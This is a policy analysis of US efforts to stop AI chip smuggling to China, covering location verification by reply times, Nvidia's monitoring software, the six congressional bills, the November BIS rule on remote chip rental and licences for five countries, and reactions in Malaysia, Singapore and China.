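IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. Reply times help only with the first. A Blackwell chip in Malaysia would pass a location check whether a Malaysian hospital was using it or ByteDance was renting it, and even if the data centre had a secret Chinese owner. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection and casts doubt on whether the method would work at scale.

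Smugglers could also disconnect the chips from the internet so that they don't respond to location checks. A missing response is suspicious, but chips in storage don't respond either, and some legitimate data centres stay offline for security. Someone would still have to visit to find out why a chip wasn't responding.

The two methods could have worked together in the Super Micro case. A replica server with a copied serial-number sticker has no private key, so it could not have signed a message. If the real servers had been online before they left for China, they would have stopped replying in spring 2025, months before Super Micro's August audit. Company-1 could have said that the servers were in storage, but BIS would still have had a reason to send an inspector.

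The private key is another weak point. If smugglers extracted it, a device in Malaysia could answer location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. This would be difficult, but smugglers would have physical access to the chip and a lot of money at stake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a further check in which neighbouring systems confirm that they are still together. Anyone stealing or smuggling a system would then have to move the whole group, though this check alone would not reveal where the group had gone.

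Someone must also keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be. Otherwise, a lawful resale from Malaysia to Germany would look like smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends making one organisation responsible for this record, even when a chip changes hands several times. The organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

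CSET concludes that reply-time checks backed by physical inspections are the most practical system. They would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. This is a more cautious version of Alperovitch's view. He called chip location the "most promising near-term tool" against smuggling, but described it as a way to help investigators, not as a kill switch or an enforcement mechanism on its own.

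### Tests and Nvidia's software

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. This shows that the measurement works, but not that it would withstand determined cheating across millions of chips.

Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence service already has many of the necessary parts. A data centre installs a small program that reports its chips' temperature, faults and performance. The service can also check a chip's identity and settings every day using a signature from the chip. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software was designed to estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

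Customers choose whether to install the service, and smugglers presumably won't. Its signed checks work only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin, so they don't cover the H100s and H200s in many of the court cases.

Nvidia has been reluctant to endorse mandatory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters' questions about his account. Nvidia's own software makes Foster's account believable, at least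 for newer chips. The association's doubts could still be justified, because it is harder to build tracking that works against smugglers than tracking that works for willing customers.

### Security, privacy, cost and trust

Nvidia's main public objection is about security. When it announced the monitoring software in December 2025, Nvidia said its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that attackers could also use. Supporters answer that replying to a message does not require a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill bars any requirement for kill switches. Software that every data centre had to run could still contain ordinary bugs, so outside experts would need to be able to inspect it, as they can with Nvidia's open-source program.

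The privacy risk is fairly small for the people whose data the chips process, because the landmark doesn't need to see that data. The risk is greater for the companies that own the chips, because whoever runs the system would learn roughly where the chips are and how many are online, information useful to a competitor. CSET therefore recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers instead of Nvidia.

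Cost estimates differ widely. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET expects a "non-trivial" cost. The IAPS figure probably covers only part of the expense, because a full system would also need a chip registry and people to investigate missing replies. But $1 million is less than the price of five servers in the Thai case, and even a much more expensive system could be worthwhile if it stopped one large shipment.

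Foreign customers may be harder to reassure. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, according to The Decoder, and buyers in friendly countries may not want their data centres sending information to an American company or government. Customers who keep their systems offline could have on-site audits instead, but those would require inspectors, who are in short supply. Customers who refuse both tracking and audits could turn to Huawei, if it can supply them.

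## The bills and rules the committee asked for

Inspections, fines and tracking can only enforce existing limits. In April 2026 those limits had large gaps, and the House China Committee asked Congress to close them with six bills. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed part of the problem itself on 16 November, when it issued a rule requiring licences for large-scale chip rentals to Chinese companies and for chip shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

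Moolenaar welcomed the rule that day as "an important step" in the Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Neither he nor BIS attributed the rule to the hearing. The law firm Wiley's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls it "long-awaited". The rule came out days after Huang resigned from Nvidia, when, according to Morrison Foerster, people were predicting intense oversight from Congress.

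### The six bills

Two of the bills deal with legal sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would require export licences for advanced AI chips going to "countries of concern" and replace the current review process with closer government oversight of the most important sales, according to the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Chips above BIS's thresholds already need a licence to go to China, so much of the bill's value would come from putting that requirement into law. BIS loosened its policy on the H200 in January 2026 without asking for public comment, which no administration could do with a statute.

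The SCALE Act would base export limits on what China can produce itself. Chinese companies could not import an advanced American chip until a Chinese-made alternative was available in large numbers. The limits would rise as Huawei improved, so they would not go out of date as BIS's fixed thresholds do. The bill is also consistent with part of Nvidia's argument for selling to China, because it would allow sales where an American chip takes business from a Chinese one.

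Measuring Chinese production would be difficult. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 is about four times the maximum US officials gave, and a limit based on the higher estimate could be much looser.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would let BIS restrict cloud access the way it controls exports. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, three months before the hearing, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. BIS based its November rule on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, so it evidently did not think it needed the bill to restrict rentals.

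Of the bills, the Chip Security Act (S. 1705 and H.R. 3447) addresses smuggling most directly, because it would require a way to check where exported chips are. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, supports it, but the Semiconductor Industry Association doubts that the technology is ready.

The STOP Shells Act (H.R. 4530) targets shell companies. A buyer with a Chinese parent already needs a licence for advanced AI chips wherever the buyer is located, so the harder problem is identifying the parent. Megaspeed appeared on paper to be a Singaporean company, and a stricter licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries would not have changed that.

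The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) covers chipmaking machines. The State and Commerce Departments would first have to ask allies to adopt matching restrictions. If gaps remained, the departments would close them alone by using the foreign direct product rule, controlling foreign machines with more than a set share of American content, or restricting how buyers use the machines. Asking first makes sense because American suppliers provided only 9 percent of China's imports of this equipment in 2025. Acting alone would subject Dutch and Japanese companies to limits that their own governments had declined to impose. But if Epoch AI is right that controls on machines and memory hold Huawei back, this bill could do more to limit China's own chip production than the other five bills.

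On 22 April, six days after the hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control bills. After committee approval, a bill still needs the approval of the full House, the Senate and the president. Any of the six bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Who wrote the November rule

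The Treasury Department and the president's National Security Council, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ordered and drafted the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS still has to interpret the rule, decide on applications and catch violators, so it must deal with any ambiguity in a text it did not write.

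The rule is 132 pages long, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", which applies before the public can comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule afterwards.

In the rule, "SI semiconductor" means an AI chip, because an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence".

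### The new limits on renting

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to an overseas data centre that will provide significant computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limits apply to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes them as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries. The rule is meant to reach data centres outside those countries, since the rentals that worried the committee were in places such as Malaysia.

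"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's usual measure of chip power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. It is about 300 B200s by Epoch AI's conversion, which would fit in 38 ordinary servers. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the limit.

This threshold seems well chosen to stop a company from training a leading model in one place. Will DePue estimated the size of five Chinese training runs on Blackwell chips, and all five would have been over the limit. A university renting a few dozen chips would be far below it.

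A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting 250 B200s from each of several operators. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. Training one model across several sites would probably require such links. A company could run separate experiments or answer users' questions without them, so it could still do plenty of useful work on chips rented in small batches. An operator also might not know that its customer was renting elsewhere.

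The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to Alibaba on a large scale, someone must first get a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Export rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but this rule does not exempt foreign-made servers that contain American chips.

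### Why the rule may face legal trouble

Wiley notes that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. The firm reads the November rule as narrowing that position.

This history makes it harder for BIS to argue that some earlier rentals were already illegal, because an operator could point to two official opinions in its favour. BIS's best answer is that the opinions concerned the cloud service, while the licence requirement concerned the chips, including chips ordered on a Chinese company's behalf.

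The new rule uses the same distinction. It controls the delivery of chips to a data centre and changes in what the data centre does with them, but it does not ban the sale of computing time as such. US export regulations already count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a "transfer", so BIS has some basis for requiring a licence when an operator takes on a large Chinese customer.

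That reasoning applies less well to operators that already had such customers, because their chips are in place and the use has not changed. BIS says they must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like a threat to block their future chip purchases than a penalty for continuing to rent out the chips they have. An operator planning to expand would take the threat seriously, but one that had bought all the chips it wanted might not. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's legal position by giving it authority over remote access itself.

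BIS will consider applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. This creates another odd difference between buying and renting. BIS will presume denial if ByteDance applies to buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but not if a Malaysian operator applies to rent the same chips to ByteDance. How much the rule reduces China's access to computing power will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants.

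### Licences for five countries

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless an exemption applies. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. That should help if smugglers shift to other countries, although the government would have to notice first. The Philippines, where Aolani plans to install some of its new chips, is not on the list.

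The main exemption is for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter files monthly reports. The older requirement still applies to exports for anyone with a Chinese parent. A seller that knew a Californian company had a Chinese parent would therefore need a licence, even though the exemption alone might seem to cover that company.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over their Asian competitors. Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, can keep bringing in chips as long as its suppliers report them, while a Malaysian company building there has to wait for BIS approval.

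Goods already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period.

### Chip orders at foundries

The third part of the rule concerns Sophgo's alleged trick of ordering chips from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's processors. BIS had first responded in January 2025 by telling foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips, whatever the customer claimed. These orders would then need a licence if the chips were going to a restricted destination or customer.

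In an April notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) set out three ways a foundry could overcome the presumption. One involved BIS-approved chip designers, another involved BIS-approved packaging companies, and the third involved designers that counted as "authorised" because they met certain criteria.

The November rule gives designers fewer of these options if they are in places that need a licence for AI chips. The rule adds five countries to those places, so a design company in Singapore now faces more scrutiny. This is sensible because a Chinese company that can no longer order through a Chinese designer might well set one up in Singapore. However, foundries may also be slower to accept orders from genuine Singaporean designers.

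The last part of the rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Without that reach, the new limits on data centres would be much easier to avoid.

### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data-centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Shares in MN Holdings, a company in the industry, fell as much as 19 percent the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

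The government's first response was to cooperate. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said data-centre operators should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially explained its requirements. Companies also wanted an explanation, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes a need for guidance and support with the new licences.

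By 1 December Johari was complaining that Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rule. He asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request was reasonable, because inspectors need to know which warehouses to check. Malaysia can help only if BIS shares the names, and BIS will soon have many of them, because licence applications identify the buyers and the monthly reports should cover exempt American companies.

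On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a requirement that chips American companies produce there go only to the United States, but would not impose similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as his answer to the November rule. But BIS's summary of the rule contains no such condition and mostly concerns chips entering Malaysia, not chips made there. Anwar had discussed the matter with the US trade representative and referred to "existing agreements", so he may have been describing a wider trade negotiation.

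The United States can require a licence without Malaysia's consent, because American export law binds the seller and still applies to the chip after it arrives. But BIS needs local help with inspections and arrests, and a government that feels bullied may be slow to provide it.

Singapore's government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). Two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies, Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports. By 18 November, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on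 arrangements* (2026). Such arrangements might eventually make it easier for Singaporean companies to get licences, but the agreement to follow up does not exempt them.

### China's response

China's Foreign Ministry had complained of "long-arm jurisdiction". The Commerce Ministry went further, threatening unspecified "countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries also complained that the rule went against understandings between the two governments, and the Commerce Ministry attributed these understandings to the countries' leaders.

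Beijing's objection to the rule was slightly awkward. It opposed American limits on chips that Chinese companies used abroad, but it had itself been limiting imports of H200s and steering companies towards domestic chips. The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants Huawei to have the home market while Chinese AI companies keep training on Nvidia chips elsewhere.

### Gaps that remain

The rule does not stop sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States, because those sales are not exports. Megaspeed's supply route shows how much this matters. The table describes a similar company in Malaysia with no known Chinese parent, because BIS has since put Megaspeed on its Entity List.

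| Step | Licence before the rule | Licence now |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to a Chinese-owned server maker in California | No | No |
| The server maker ships servers to the Malaysian operator | No | Yes |
| The operator rents them to a Chinese company | Generally no | Yes, above the threshold |

For this route, the gap is less serious than before, because BIS can now stop the servers at the second step. It matters more if the California company intends to break the law, because it can smuggle the chips abroad once it has them, as Alan Hao Hsu's Houston company did.

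Data centres in the United States are also largely outside the new limits, which apply to chips that go abroad. On its face, the rule does not require an operator in Virginia to get a licence before renting Blackwell chips to ByteDance, though American authorities could at least demand the operator's records and send investigators. The committee had asked for restrictions on domestic data centres too, and the Remote Access Security Act could give BIS a clearer basis for them.

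The rule also leaves a gap for weaker chips. It covers only hardware that BIS already controls, so Nvidia can keep selling cards that fall below the thresholds, such as the RTX PRO 5500. Chinese companies had ordered millions of them. The SCALE Act might tighten or loosen those thresholds, depending on how the government judged Chinese production.

A Chinese company that finishes training a model in Malaysia can also generally still copy it to China, unless the operator's licence forbids it. BIS deleted the export category for model weights, which it had never enforced, when it removed the AI Diffusion Rule. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February to get a licence, so some of the training now under way could finish before then.

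BIS has also paused a rule that would have made the Entity List harder to evade. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. BIS suspended the change that November for a year (Federal Register, 2025). It has since extended the suspension, according to *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. The pause matters less for advanced AI chips than for goods controlled mainly through the Entity List, because the chips need a licence anyway if the buyer has a Chinese parent.
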